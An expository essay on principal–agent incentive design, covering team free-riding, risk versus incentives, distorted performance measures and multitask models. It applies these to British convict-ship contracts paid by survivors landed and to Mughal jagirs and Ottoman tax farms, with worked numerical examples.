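# Rewarding agents for the results of the domain they control: when it serves the whole and when it leads to exploitation

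## The principal's problem and the basic model

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to get something done but cannot fully see what the agent does. Examples include shareholders and managers, rulers and provincial governors, and landowners and tenants. The agent may act in ways that raise his own payoff but lower their joint payoff, and the principal cannot tell, or cannot prove, that he did so. Economists call this moral hazard. A common response is to put each agent in charge of a domain, such as a ship, a district, a branch or a task, and reward him for what it yields. Some agents then look after the domain as if it were their own, while others strip it.

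Adam Smith already argued in the eighteenth century that sharecropping gives tenants too little reason to improve the land, according to *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize.

Take a grain farm whose owner lives in a distant town and leaves a manager in charge. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent, and the domain is the farm, including its soil, barns, draught animals and labourers. The owner cannot see how carefully the manager works, but he can see how much grain the farm sells, and he may promise the manager a share of the sales. Sales are then the performance measure, and the share, b, is how much the manager's pay rises when sales rise by one unit. This reward is local because it depends on the one farm. If the owner has twenty farms and pays every manager out of the combined harvest, the reward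 is global.

The manager can sell more grain this year by draining the wet field and weeding on time. He can also do it by skipping the fallow, selling the seed corn, and working the animals and labourers to exhaustion. "Exploitation of the domain" means action that benefits the agent while lowering the domain's total value, which includes future harvests and the welfare of the people who live and work on the farm. The labourers' welfare counts whether or not the owner cares about it, so a manager who ruins them is exploiting the farm even if the owner gets exactly what he wants.

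The manager can pay the owner a fixed rent and keep whatever the domain yields beyond it, which makes him the residual claimant and sets his share b to 1. The Academy calls this a franchise contract and shows that it gives the right incentives to an agent who is indifferent to risk and can afford the fee. The size of the rent only determines how the two divide the gain, provided the manager does at least as well as he could elsewhere. But the manager may fear a bad harvest or lack the money for the rent, and his lease may end before damage to the domain shows. The contract also affects the labourers, who never agreed to it.

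### Why a share of the whole is a weak reward

An owner who wants all of his farms to do well could pay everybody out of the total output, but this encourages free-riding. Suppose that n agents each choose an effort a, that each unit of effort adds one unit to total output, and that effort costs the agent a²/2. The marginal cost of effort is a and its marginal benefit is 1, so the efficient effort is 1. An agent who receives one nth of the total gains only 1/n from each unit he adds, so he chooses a = 1/n. With ten agents, each supplies a tenth of the efficient effort, and the surplus per agent (output minus the cost of effort) drops from 0.5 to 0.095.

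Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no sharing rule, equal or not, gives efficient effort if it always pays out exactly the output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the proof. If everyone is supplying efficient effort and one agent slackens just enough to lower total output by a small amount ε, he saves about ε in effort cost, because at the efficient point the last unit of effort costs what it produces. To deter him, the rule must cut his pay by at least what he saves. But only the total can be observed, so nobody knows who slackened, and the rule must cut the pay of all n agents by about ε each, or nε in all. A rule that pays out exactly the output, even one with jumps or thresholds, can cut total pay by only ε, the amount by which output fell.

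An outsider who keeps the output not paid to the agents does help. In Border's example, each agent receives a bonus slightly larger than his cost of efficient effort if total output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. The bonuses add up to less than the output. Anyone who shirks loses his whole bonus, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Holmström saw administering such schemes, which do not balance the budget, as a new role for the principal. He also thought they gave a reason why firms with a partly separate owner may outperform partnerships.

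This repair is fragile. Suppose ten agents must together produce 10 to earn a bonus of 0.6 each. If each expects the others to do nothing, none will try, since one agent alone would need an effort of 10 at a cost of 50. The principal also gains if the team narrowly fails, because he keeps 4 when it succeeds and 9.9 when it falls short by 0.1. However, the theorem rules out little more than full efficiency. The Academy cites later work in which Legros, with Matsushima and with Matthews, found that schemes with a balanced budget can often come close to efficient effort if they allow small deviations from it that make individual cheating easier to spot. Designers of software agents use a different repair called the difference reward, which is the system's result minus what it would have been had the agent been absent or taken a fixed default action.

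### What strong local pay costs

A local reward restores the link between what an agent does and what he earns, and people respond to it. In one study that the Academy reviews, Edward Lazear examined an auto glass company that moved from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from more productive workers choosing to work there.

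The cost is risk. Harvests depend on rain as well as on work, so a manager with a large share of the harvest also has a large share of the weather. The standard model puts this as follows. Output is y = a + ε, where ε is luck, with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is a fixed sum plus by. Effort costs ca²/2, and r measures how averse the agent is to risk. The agent works until the marginal cost of effort, ca, equals b, which gives a = b/c. His pay varies with variance b²σ², and bearing that variation is as bad for him as losing rb²σ²/2 for certain. The principal ends up covering this loss, because the agent would otherwise turn the job down. Their joint surplus is therefore

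b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2,

and it is greatest at

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derive this formula in a slightly more general form. The best share is 1 only when there is no luck or the agent does not mind it. It is a half if rcσ² equals 1 and a quarter if rcσ² equals 3. The cost parameter c matters because effort responds to a higher share at a rate of 1/c, so when c is high, raising the share adds risk but little effort. Global pay also does badly here. If luck is independent across n farms, their total has n times the variance of one farm, and the best share of the total is only 1/(1 + rcnσ²), even with an outsider to break the budget.

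A principal could set a target instead of paying a constant share, and many do. James Mirrlees showed that, in theory, a severe penalty for very bad results can come close to full incentives while exposing the agent to almost no risk. But agents watch their results come in and adjust. In Holmström's example, a salesperson near the end of the month who is hopelessly short of her target, or already past it, pushes her remaining sales into the next month. Under a constant share, every sale earns her the same whenever she makes it.

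The formula implies weaker incentives where results are noisier, but studies have not consistently supported this prediction. Some studies of chief executives find the expected pattern, others find the reverse or nothing, and the Academy describes the evidence from franchising, retailing and sharecropping as equally mixed. Selection explains part of the inconsistency. Ackerberg and Botticini found that less risk-averse tenants in Renaissance Italy took the riskier crops, and after correcting for this, they found support for the theory in farm contracts. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, offered another explanation. In an unpredictable setting, the principal does not know what the agent should do, so he leaves decisions to the agent and pays for results. In a predictable one, he can give orders, check on them, and pay a wage. This explanation seems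 more relevant to a ruler with a distant province, who knows little about it and pays for results even though they are noisy.

The principal might also base the agent's pay on something besides his own output. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, from 1979, an additional signal is worth using if, and only if, it carries information about what the agent did that the existing measure does not. He illustrates it with burglary insurance. A householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thieves take, so he should bear a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss, whatever its size. On the farm, the neighbours' harvests are informative because they get the same rain. A poor crop in a year when the neighbours did well is evidence of slack, and the manager's pay should reflect it. If the neighbours' luck has nothing to do with his,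 their harvests should not affect his pay. A tournament, which rewards only rank among agents, takes such comparison to its extreme. Later results, such as the state of the soil three years on, can also be evidence of how the manager farmed.

The principle holds only when the agent's one choice is how hard to work. The Academy notes that if he can also choose between kinds of work, the best contract may ignore perfectly informative signals.

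### When the measure and the value differ

Measured output often differs from what the principal wants by more than luck, the only difference considered so far. Gibbons admits that the classic model cannot represent the problem in the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of Gibbons's examples is Sears, which paid the mechanics in its auto-repair shops based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992 as California officials prepared to close the shops.

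Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts in which the agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, and Gibbons gives a simple version. The agent chooses two actions at once, a = (a₁, a₂). Their value to the principal is f·a, which is shorthand for f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The measure is g·a, or g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The agent's cost is |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared actions. Leave risk out. With a share b of the measure, the agent sets a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg. Nothing about f enters his choice. The surplus is b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2, and it is greatest at

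b = f·g/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g when one draws them as arrows. Gibbons calls the two factors scaling and alignment. If the agent can move the measure a long way while hardly moving the value, |f|/|g| is small and so is the best share. Alignment, cos θ, is 1 when actions raise the measure in the same proportions in which they raise value, and 0 when the two arrows stand at right angles, in which case pay on this measure is useless. A little algebra shows that the best share secures a fraction cos²θ of the surplus that direct control of the agent's actions would give. At an angle of 45 degrees half of it is gone.

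Suppose the farm manager can cultivate or strip the land, each in any nonnegative amount. A unit of cultivation adds 1 to this year's sales and has no other effect. A unit of stripping also adds 1 to this year's sales, but it takes 1.5 from later harvests and from the labourers, for a net effect of −0.5. Then f = (1, −0.5) and g = (1, 1).

| What the manager's pay depends on | Cultivating | Stripping | This year's sales | Value | Surplus |
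|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, b = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Sales, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sales, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cultivation only, b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the formula, the best share of sales is 0.25, which gives a surplus of 0.0625. If the measure records only cultivation, g = (1, 0), the best share is 1 and the surplus is 0.5, eight times as much. With any share of sales above one half, the surplus is negative, so the owner and manager together would be better off if the manager did nothing. The sales column is worrying because sales are highest where the surplus is lowest, so an owner who judged the scheme by sales would conclude that the full share was a great success.

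It also matters whose values f describes. An owner who counts neither the later harvests nor the labourers has f = (1, 1), the same as g. By his values there is no distortion, the full share is ideal, and the surplus is 1. The manager acts as before, and the surplus is still −0.5 when the losses to later harvests and labourers are included.

Baker found that pay based on such measures generally falls short of the best outcome even when the agent is indifferent to risk. Distortion is therefore a separate defect from noise, and a bolder manager or steadier weather would not remove it. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses distortion and noise to describe performance measures in general. In the model here, noise of variance σ² in the measure lowers the best share further, to f·g/(|g|² + rσ²).

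A performance measure can correlate closely with value and still be a bad one to reward, as Gibbons explains, drawing on Baker. A division's earnings and its company's stock price can correlate strongly because both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect everything whose benefits come later. Similarly, grain sales and the value of the farm both rise in wet years, but you can't tell from this whether the manager raised sales by draining the field or by selling the seed corn.

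### Tasks that no measure covers

In Gibbons's version, effort on one action does not make the other harder. But a manager with limited hours has less time for one task when he spends more on another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes the case where the agent's cost depends only on his total effort, however he divides it. It also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and, up to that amount, do not mind how they divide it.

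One of their examples is a contractor remodelling a house. Anyone can check whether he finishes on time, but no contract can measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless if any of them is missing. If the owner offers a bonus for speed, every hour of care costs the contractor part of the bonus, so he gives the job no care. With a flat fee, he works his ordinary amount and divides it as the owner asks. The flat fee is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. This result was meant to explain why contracts so seldom reward results that are easy to observe.

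Holmström and Milgrom's model of asset ownership comes even closer to the stripped farm. A worker produces goods for sale and also changes the value of a productive asset through care or neglect, but no one can measure that change. When the employer owns the asset, any bonus on output draws the worker's attention away from upkeep, so the wage should be flat. Piece rates, for example, can lead workers to abuse shared machines. When the worker owns the asset, he bears any loss in its value, and the contract should reward output strongly because he would otherwise put too much effort into upkeep and produce too little. Holmström and Milgrom thought fast food fitted this model. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their outlets at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept what remained after costs. Managers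 of company-owned outlets ran nearly identical restaurants but typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit.

Field evidence supports the basic mechanism. In an experiment in Chinese factories that the Academy cites, Hong and colleagues found that a piece-rate bonus raised output and lowered quality. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer found that teachers whose pay was tied to test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the tests but showed little sign of teaching more or better otherwise. Slade's study of petrol stations tests the mechanism more directly, because it examines the contracts themselves. Oil companies rewarded fuel sales more strongly at stations that also repaired cars, where the two jobs compete for attention, than at stations with a shop, where customers who come for one thing tend to buy the other.

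The case for flat pay relies heavily on the assumption that an agent without a bonus still does useful work and follows instructions. This is reasonable for a salaried office employee. Holmström argues that firms can use weak incentives because they can also set rules, fix hours, ban outside work, and split a job so that one person produces and another looks after the equipment. All of these need someone on the spot to check that people comply. A principal months away by ship has few such people, and they are agents too. This is probably why distant rulers have so often resorted to strong local rewards with a poor measure, the combination that does worst in the farm example.

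### Four questions for any domain

The models suggest what to ask wherever an agent's reward depends on the results of a domain he controls.

1. What does the principal measure? The thing to compare is what raises the measure with what raises the value of the domain, and a close correlation between the two in past records does not settle it.

2. For how long is the agent exposed to the results? In the farm example, a manager who bears two thirds of the later loss from stripping gains nothing by it, since the 1 he adds to sales now costs him 1 afterwards. Length of tenure is the usual way to create such exposure, and it is what separated some Mughal and Ottoman revenue holders from others. The economist Mancur Olson's "encompassing interest", a stake in a territory's income large enough to make its holder care about total output, also depends on the holder expecting to stay.

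3. Who else is affected? A manager who dams the stream raises his own harvest and lowers his neighbour's. This is a spillover, and a local reward leaves it out however well it measures the manager's own farm.

4. What power does the agent have over the people in the domain? Stripping takes effort, and in the example it costs the manager as much as cultivating does. If he can force the labourers to bear part of that cost, he will do more of it. Suppose that coercion halves his own cost of stripping. At any share of sales he then strips twice as much as he cultivates, the damage cancels the whole value of the cultivation, and the best share of sales is zero.

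## Convict ships to Australia: paying for passengers landed alive

Between 1787 and 1868, Britain landed nearly 159,000 convicts in Australia, most of them from hired merchant ships. The government was the principal, and each ship was a domain. The agent was at first the contractor who supplied the ships, and later also the master and the surgeon who ran them. Nobody in London could see what happened during a voyage, which took four to eight months, but an official at the port of arrival could count the people who landed.

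This makes the convict ships a favourite example in economics teaching, but the textbook version overstates how quickly survival improved. In that version, captains were paid for each convict who boarded, and a great many died, until the government switched in 1793 to paying for each one who walked off the ship and survival jumped to 99 percent. The government did start paying for survivors at about that time, but survival did not reach 99 percent until after 1815, and several other things had changed by then.

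### Hiring by the ton, then by the head

Botany Baymen's *Transportation Contracts* (2024), a page on a website about the early convict trade, explains that before the American Revolution, merchants who carried convicts to North America sold the convicts' labour on arrival. A merchant therefore lost a sale whenever a convict died at sea. New South Wales had no settlers to buy labour in 1787, so merchants no longer had this financial reason to keep convicts alive, and the government had to decide what to pay for instead.

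The government hired ships for the First Fleet much as it did for troops. According to Bateson's *The Convict Ships* (1959), it paid ten shillings (half a pound) per ton of ship per month, plus a daily food allowance for each person. Long stops for fresh meat and vegetables therefore cost the contractor, William Richards, little or nothing. Richards also hoped for more government business, and Donaldson's *Contracts and convicts* (2017) reports that he spent more on good provisions than he had to. Arthur Phillip, who was going out as governor, sailed with the fleet and supervised the work. A little over 3 percent of the convicts died on the voyage.

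This was expensive, and the contract for the Second Fleet of 1790 went to the lowest bidder, Camden, Calvert & King, a large London shipping firm that also traded in slaves. The firm received a flat fee for every convict who boarded, to cover passage, food and clothing. Bateson puts the fee at £17 7s. 6d., while Sturgess (2024) puts it at £17 17s. 6d. in *Two Ships Too Many*. The firm kept whatever it did not spend, so it gained from a quick passage and small rations, and it could sell leftover provisions in Sydney. It could even gain from a death. In 1789 the government was paying another contractor sixpence a day to feed each convict. At that rate, food for a 160-day passage cost £4, and the firm would save nearly all of it if a convict died in the first week.

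The largest of the three ships, the *Neptune*, took on 421 men and 78 women. By Donaldson's figures, 158 of these 499 people died, 269 were incapacitated when they landed, and only 72 arrived in decent health. Sturgess (2025) estimates in *Australia's Death Fleet* that about half of the men died, including deaths before sailing and in the four months after landing. No other ship did as badly in the eighty years of transportation.

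The flat fee explains some of this. The owners assumed in their instructions that the master, Donald Trail, would sail to New South Wales without stopping, and he gave the convicts three pints of drinking water a day, where the First Fleet had usually given four. He stopped at the Cape only because the naval agent on board, a government officer, ordered him to do so on account of scurvy. Crew members gave credible evidence that the steward weighed out the rations with light weights, and one quartermaster swore that the firm's managing partner had promised the steward a reward for making the provisions last. Their testimony needs careful handling, however, because a lawyer campaigning against Trail wrote or rewrote much of it and also forged a letter from a convict who never existed.

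Sturgess nevertheless thinks typhus was the most likely main cause of death. The male convicts came from a prison hulk at Plymouth where an outbreak had recently tripled the death rate, and they brought the lice that carry the disease. The *Scarborough*, in the same fleet, lost almost as large a share of its convicts under John Marshall, whom people generally considered a decent man. He had carried convicts in the same ship in the First Fleet and lost fewer than 1 percent. Both the contract and the infections that came aboard had changed between his two voyages.

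Camden, Calvert & King also carried the Third Fleet in 1791, under a contract they signed before news of the Second Fleet disaster reached England. By Bateson's figures, about 9 percent of the convicts on those ships died, against 26 percent on the Second Fleet. Mortality fell by about two thirds even though nobody was yet paying for survivors.

### A price on survival

Paying for results was fairly new in government contracting, but it had well-known advocates. *John Hunter* (Sturgess, 2026) cites Jeremy Bentham, who discussed in 1779 how money could bring a contractor's self-interest into line with his public duty. Bentham later wrote this into the contract for his proposed prison, the Panopticon. In 1780 Edmund Burke told Parliament that he knew of no way to get a duty performed except to give the officer responsible a direct interest in performing it.

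Parliament soon applied the idea at sea. Dolben's Act of 1788, which regulated British slave ships, made bonuses compulsory. If fewer than 2 percent of the captives died on the Atlantic crossing, the master received £100 and the surgeon £50. If the figure was higher but no more than 3 percent, they received half as much. On a ship with 300 captives, the sixth death would cost the master £50 and the tenth another £50. Deaths after the tenth would cost him nothing under the Act, which is the same weakness as in the salesperson's monthly target.

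In June 1791 the Home Secretary, Henry Dundas, asked the Treasury to consider paying convict contractors by results. The Treasury doubted that contractors would accept so much risk, and suggested a flat fee plus a bonus for every convict landed alive. In the basic model, this sort of compromise works best when luck affects the results and the agent dislikes risk. Richards accepted such terms in 1792 for ships carrying Irish convicts. He received £17 for each convict who boarded and another £5 for each one who landed in satisfactory health.

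The five pounds paid for each convict landed alive was only a little more than the cost of feeding one for the whole passage at sixpence a day, so a contractor lost little if a convict died early. Bateson suspected that the payment was too low, but he thought it an improvement that dead convicts were no longer worth more to the contractor than living ones.

The government then began to reward the people who ran the ships. For the *Surprize*'s 1794 voyage, it promised her master, her surgeon and an official travelling out to supervise convicts in the colony a guinea (21 shillings) each for every convict landed. All 83 convicts survived. On some other ships the master could earn £50 for careful supervision, and the surgeon ten shillings for each convict landed in good health. Sturgess believes that the bonuses became a formal system in 1795, although the records are incomplete.

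### Four voyages

The following ships help to separate the effect of payment from the effects of care and disease. The deaths are mostly those at sea.

| Ship and year of sailing | Payment for each convict landed | Government officer aboard | Convicts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neptune*, 1790 | None | Naval agent | 499 | 158 |
| *Royal Admiral*, 1792 | None | Naval surgeon | 348 | 12 |
| *Boddingtons*, 1793 | £5 | Naval surgeon | 145 | 1 |
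| *Hillsborough*, 1798 | £4 10s. 6d. | None | 300 | 95 |

The *Boddingtons* is the best evidence for the textbook story. She sailed under Richards's new contract, and only one convict died, even though many had come aboard sickly after seven weeks confined in another vessel. But the £5 went to the contractor and seems not to have influenced the master. Richard Kent, the naval surgeon aboard, complained that the master ignored his orders about cleanliness and said he "only came in the ship to navigate her". Kent himself organised the convicts to keep order and clean their own quarters. He had an obvious reason to praise his own efforts in a report to the Home Department, but if his account is roughly right, much of the credit belongs to him, and he earned twelve shillings a day however many convicts lived.

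The government considered a landing payment for the *Royal Admiral* but did not adopt it, and neither the naval surgeon nor the convict overseer received a bonus. The overseer, George Thompson, had worked on a prison hulk. He had the convicts choose an inspector from among themselves, and he persuaded the ship's officers that an informer had invented a mutiny plot. The crew took off most of the men's irons before the ship left English waters. The men went on deck in groups of thirty for two-hour watches, and washed and changed their clothes twice a week. John Hunter, a later governor, cited the ship as a model for all others.

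Even so, almost 10 percent of her convicts died, according to Sturgess, who includes the three months after landing. Bateson's figure of 12 deaths is only 3.4 percent of those aboard, so some twenty more people must have died ashore. A bonus for each convict landed alive would have been paid for those twenty too. Counting survivors three months later would not have been a simple solution, because by then the colony's food and hospital also affected who lived. Results should be measured where the agent's control ends, and the measure should include people's condition as well as their survival. Richards's contract did this on paper by requiring "satisfactory health". The *Royal Admiral* arrived with 83 convicts on the sick list, which would have been a useful warning.

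The *Hillsborough* had a landing payment much like that of the *Boddingtons*, and almost a third of its convicts died. The men had brought typhus from Newgate prison and from the *Fortunee*, a hulk near Portsmouth. Of 90 men who came from the *Fortunee* on one day in November 1798, 13 went back sick and 34 died on the voyage. The contractor did not choose these men. He lost 95 landing payments, worth about £430, or 6 percent of the £6,758 he could have received for carrying the convicts. With a bigger landing payment, he would have lost more money to a disease that the government had put on his ship.

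This does not clear the master entirely. Hunter accused him of keeping the men locked below out of an unjustified fear of mutiny, and Sturgess agrees that more time on deck would probably have saved some of them. But he thinks the fear was justified. Of the 13 ships that took male convicts out between 1793 and 1800, two had violent uprisings and another six had active conspiracies. A master's duty to keep the ship secure therefore conflicted with his duty to keep the convicts healthy, because confining them below in irons made him safer but helped typhus and dysentery spread. A £50 bonus probably would not persuade a master to unlock the prison if he expected the prisoners to kill him.

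### When the deaths fell

*Convict Transportation to New South Wales, 1787–1849* (Sturgess, Rahman and Argyrous, 2018) is a statistical study of mortality on the convict ships. It includes the period before 1800 and uses a wider set of variables than earlier work, including inspections, contract monitoring and financial incentives. Historians had dated the main fall in mortality to 1815, when naval surgeons began to sail regularly as superintendents. Sturgess and colleagues found a larger fall in 1800, after the government began to supervise the ships' surgeons more closely. They concluded that private contracting could work as long as the government kept up effective inspection.

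They also found no correlation between crowding and deaths, although the total number of convicts aboard did matter. The *Hillsborough* had 2.3 tons of ship per person, compared with the *Neptune*'s 1.4, but still had the second-worst record. Big ships held their male convicts on the lowest deck, where the air was bad and large numbers were hard to manage.

Sturgess calculates the death rate for each period by dividing total deaths by the total number of convicts carried. The rate was 8.2 percent in 1796–1800, 3.1 percent in the next five years, and 0.8 percent after the Napoleonic Wars. These figures leave out three ships with exceptionally high mortality, and including them would make the fall after 1800 look steeper. Survival was thus about 92 percent in the years just after the supposed success of 1793, and it passed 99 percent only about two decades later.

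Bateson's counts fit the textbook story even less well. He compared 18 ships that sailed between 1792 and May 1800, in three groups of six. Every ship in the first group carried a government agent of some kind, and 11 of 567 men died. Only two ships in the second group carried an agent, and 43 of 806 men died. No ship in the third group carried one, and 175 of 1,040 men died. The death rate among men rose from 2 percent to 17 percent after the government had begun to pay for survivors. Typhus on the *Hillsborough* accounts for much of the third group's death rate, but the rate is still 11 percent without that ship.

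Bonuses may still have helped. Sturgess lists them among the measures that helped reduce deaths, and a surgeon who earned ten shillings for each survivor is unlikely to have ignored the money. But bonuses, closer inspection, written directions and compulsory journals all arrived between 1794 and 1801, so the timing of the fall in deaths doesn't show how much each contributed. Later events suggest that bonuses were not enough by themselves. They had become common by 1814, when three ships reached Sydney in quick succession with their convicts emaciated and many suffering from scurvy or typhus. The government responded by putting a naval surgeon in charge of the convicts on each ship. It eventually stopped paying contractors by the head and went back to hiring ships by the ton, while masters and surgeon-superintendents could each earn £50 for good conduct. Bateson judged that private contracting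 worked well on the whole after 1815.

### What inspection added

Sir Jeremiah Fitzpatrick, an Irish surgeon and former inspector of prisons who took over the inspection of convict ships in 1795, was responsible for much of the improvement around 1800. He revived the surgeons' bonuses, but he also went aboard before the ships sailed and sent sick men back. This addressed illness brought aboard, a cause of death that paying the master could not prevent. On the *Hillsborough* he returned nine men from the hulk *Fortunee* within six days of their arrival. Two of the three replacements from the same hulk died about six weeks later, which shows how easily an inspector could miss typhus when its early stages looked like any other fever. His superiors told him not to return convicts again without the Home Secretary's approval.

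Inspection at embarkation also makes the number landed alive a better measure of treatment at sea, because deaths among people who boarded healthy are more likely to result from how they were treated on the voyage. But a surgeon who earns a bonus for survivors and can refuse passengers has a reason to refuse anyone who looks frail. Under the instructions of 1832, surgeons were to reject convicts who had an infectious disease or whose lives the voyage would endanger, but were not to turn people away merely for old age or infirmity.

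Written instructions also told inexperienced men what good management was, which a bonus could not do. Many ships' surgeons were newly trained or had failed ashore, and a reward for survivors is of limited use to someone who does not know how to keep people alive. Fitzpatrick began to issue directions in 1797, and by 1801 all masters and surgeons were receiving detailed instructions. The surgeon had to see that the prison was swept and scraped daily, that the bedding was aired on deck, and that every convict came up at least twice in 24 hours. Nobody yet understood how typhus spread, so some of the advice, such as burning brimstone, was based on bad theory, but washing and fresh air helped.

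From 1798 surgeons also had to keep journals of sickness and treatment. By 1801 they were recording how many convicts went on deck each day, and copies of the journal went to the governor and the Transport Board in London. A journal could help an official distinguish a surgeon who had fought an epidemic from one who had ignored it, even when the same number had died. It was a weak check on its own, because a surgeon could falsify it and nobody in London read it until months after the voyage. By then it could only help to keep bad surgeons off later voyages.

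Even a diligent surgeon could do little, because the contractor employed him and the master could overrule him. Augustus Beyer was the surgeon of the *Scarborough* in 1790 and of the *Boddingtons* in 1793, with opposite results. Magistrates later found him culpable for not protesting against the master's cruelty on a third ship, the *Britannia*, which carried no government agent. The early instructions never settled who decided when the convicts could go on deck. By the mid-1820s the surgeon-superintendent had the chief say, so a reward for his care then went to someone with real control over it.

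Withholding money was still useful because the government had few other ways to punish a contractor. Lawyers advised in 1802 that courts in New South Wales could not try breaches of the contracts, and a prosecution in England meant shipping the witnesses home. But the government could withhold part of the payment until the governor certified that the master and surgeon had behaved properly. Sturgess, Argyrous and Rahman (2017), in *Commissioning Human Services*, credit the fall in deaths to combining system design, monitoring and management in this way.

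### What a count of survivors leaves out

Survival is a much better measure than the number who boarded, because a contractor can raise it only by doing something the convicts themselves want. But it covers only a small part of how they lived. Dolben's Act is the extreme case, since a master could earn his full £100 for delivering people alive into slavery.

On the Third Fleet ship *Queen*, the second mate had the ration weights scraped down and used a three-pound weight in place of a four-pound one. The convicts received 60 pounds of beef instead of 132, and 68 pounds of fish instead of 120. Yet only seven of the 155 convicts died, about half the average rate for that fleet. Under a bonus for each convict landed alive, the *Queen* would have ranked among the better ships. In November 1791, 576 convicts from the Third Fleet were under medical treatment in the colony, and Phillip thought that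 many of the new arrivals would never recover their strength.

The fraud on the *Queen* was discovered because the convicts complained and Phillip ordered an inquiry. Officials in Sydney later routinely asked newly landed convicts how they had been treated. Bateson supposes that many kept quiet for fear of what would happen to them, but enough spoke up for the governors to hear of the worst cases.

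## Mughal revenue assignments and Ottoman tax farms: how long the agent holds the domain

Unlike a convict ship, which delivered its result once, at the end of the voyage, a tax district produces revenue every year, and next year's revenue depends on whether the peasants still have seed, oxen and a reason to stay. The Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India by the late seventeenth century, and the Ottoman Empire both handed tax districts to men who kept whatever they collected beyond a fixed obligation. Their share b was therefore close to 1, and they differed from landowners mainly in how long they expected to hold the district.

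The Mughal emperor gave each of his higher officers the right to collect the land tax of an area, called a jagir, instead of a salary. The holder, or jagirdar, did not own the land and had to maintain a set number of cavalrymen. According to Wikipedia's *Jagirdari crisis*, the emperor typically moved him to another jagir every three or four years so that he would not become entrenched.

An Ottoman tax farmer bought at auction the right to collect the taxes of a district, a customs house or a salt works. He promised the treasury a fixed sum and kept whatever he collected above it. His term was usually one to three years. In 1695 the government began to sell tax farms for life, an arrangement called malikane, in return for a large first payment and yearly instalments.

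### What an improvement is worth to a temporary holder

Suppose that a holder has a district for T years. In the first year he can spend c on clearing an irrigation channel, which raises the tax yield by y in every later year. A coin next year is worth δ coins to him today, with δ below 1. He will collect the extra yield T − 1 times, so he clears the channel if

c < y(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹).

Let c = 100, y = 20 and δ = 0.9. For a permanent owner, the sum in brackets is 9 and the improvement is worth 180, which is more than its cost. A temporary holder gains from the improvement only if the sum exceeds 5, which requires a term of at least nine years. If his term is open-ended and he has a chance p of keeping the post each year, δp replaces δ and the sum becomes δp/(1 − δp). This exceeds 5 only if p is above about 93 percent.

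| How long the holder stays | What the improvement is worth to him | Does he pay 100 for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | No |
| 3 years | 34 | No |
| 8 years | 94 | No |
| 9 years | 103 | Yes |
| 10 years | 110 | Yes |
| Open-ended, 90% chance of staying each year | 85 | No |
| Open-ended, 96% chance of staying each year | 127 | Yes |
| For ever | 180 | Yes |

Uncertainty about tenure reduces the value of an improvement to the holder, even when the average tenure stays the same. A holder with a 90 percent chance of staying each year lasts ten years on average, but the improvement is worth only 85 to him, compared with 110 to a holder guaranteed ten years. Early dismissal would take away the years that count most, while an unusually long tenure would add only distant ones.

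The same inequality, reversed, shows when a holder gains by stripping the domain. Suppose he can seize the peasants' plough oxen and sell them for 100, which lowers the yield by 20 in every later year. He gains if the later yields he himself loses are worth less than 100, so anyone who would leave the channel blocked would also take the oxen. A three-year holder gains 100 and loses 34. The total loss of later yields is 180, not counting what the peasants lose.

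This idea is much older than the model. Josephus, a first-century Jewish historian, reports in his *Jewish Antiquities* that the Roman emperor Tiberius seldom replaced his provincial governors and explained why with a fable. A wounded man covered in flies asked a passer-by not to drive them off, because these flies had already drunk their fill and new ones would arrive hungry. Tiberius also argued that governors who might lose their posts at any time would hurry to take what they could, as the model predicts. The fable adds the assumption that governors eventually have enough, which is not part of the model.

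### Bernier and the jagirs

François Bernier, a French physician who was in India in the mid-seventeenth century, gave the best-known account of this reasoning. He imagined officials, jagirdars and tax farmers asking why they should spend time and money on land they could lose at any moment, when neither they nor their children would benefit. They would rather "draw from the soil all the money we can, though the peasant should starve", and leave a wilderness behind when ordered out. Bernier composed this speech himself, so it is evidence only of how an observer understood them.

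Moreland (1929), in *The Agrarian System of Moslem India*, did not consider jagirs or tax farms bad in themselves. He thought their effects depended on their conditions, above all their duration, and he found that tenures in Muslim-ruled India were ordinarily far too short, and always far too uncertain, to justify spending on development. On land that the emperor reserved for the treasury, a capable diwan, the official in charge of a province's revenue, could build up the revenue gradually. Moreland argued that a jagirdar would have been foolish to try this, because he had to expect to lose the jagir before the results appeared.

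Bernier also reported that good land lay untilled because peasants had fled to the towns, the army camps or the territories of rajas, local rulers who oppressed them less. Moreland found this report credible because it agreed with orders that the emperor Aurangzeb issued in the 1660s, which show a heavily taxed and closely disciplined peasantry whose numbers were falling. A raja who expected to keep his territory and leave it to his sons had reason to treat peasants better, as the model predicts. He may also have been lenient to attract the runaways.

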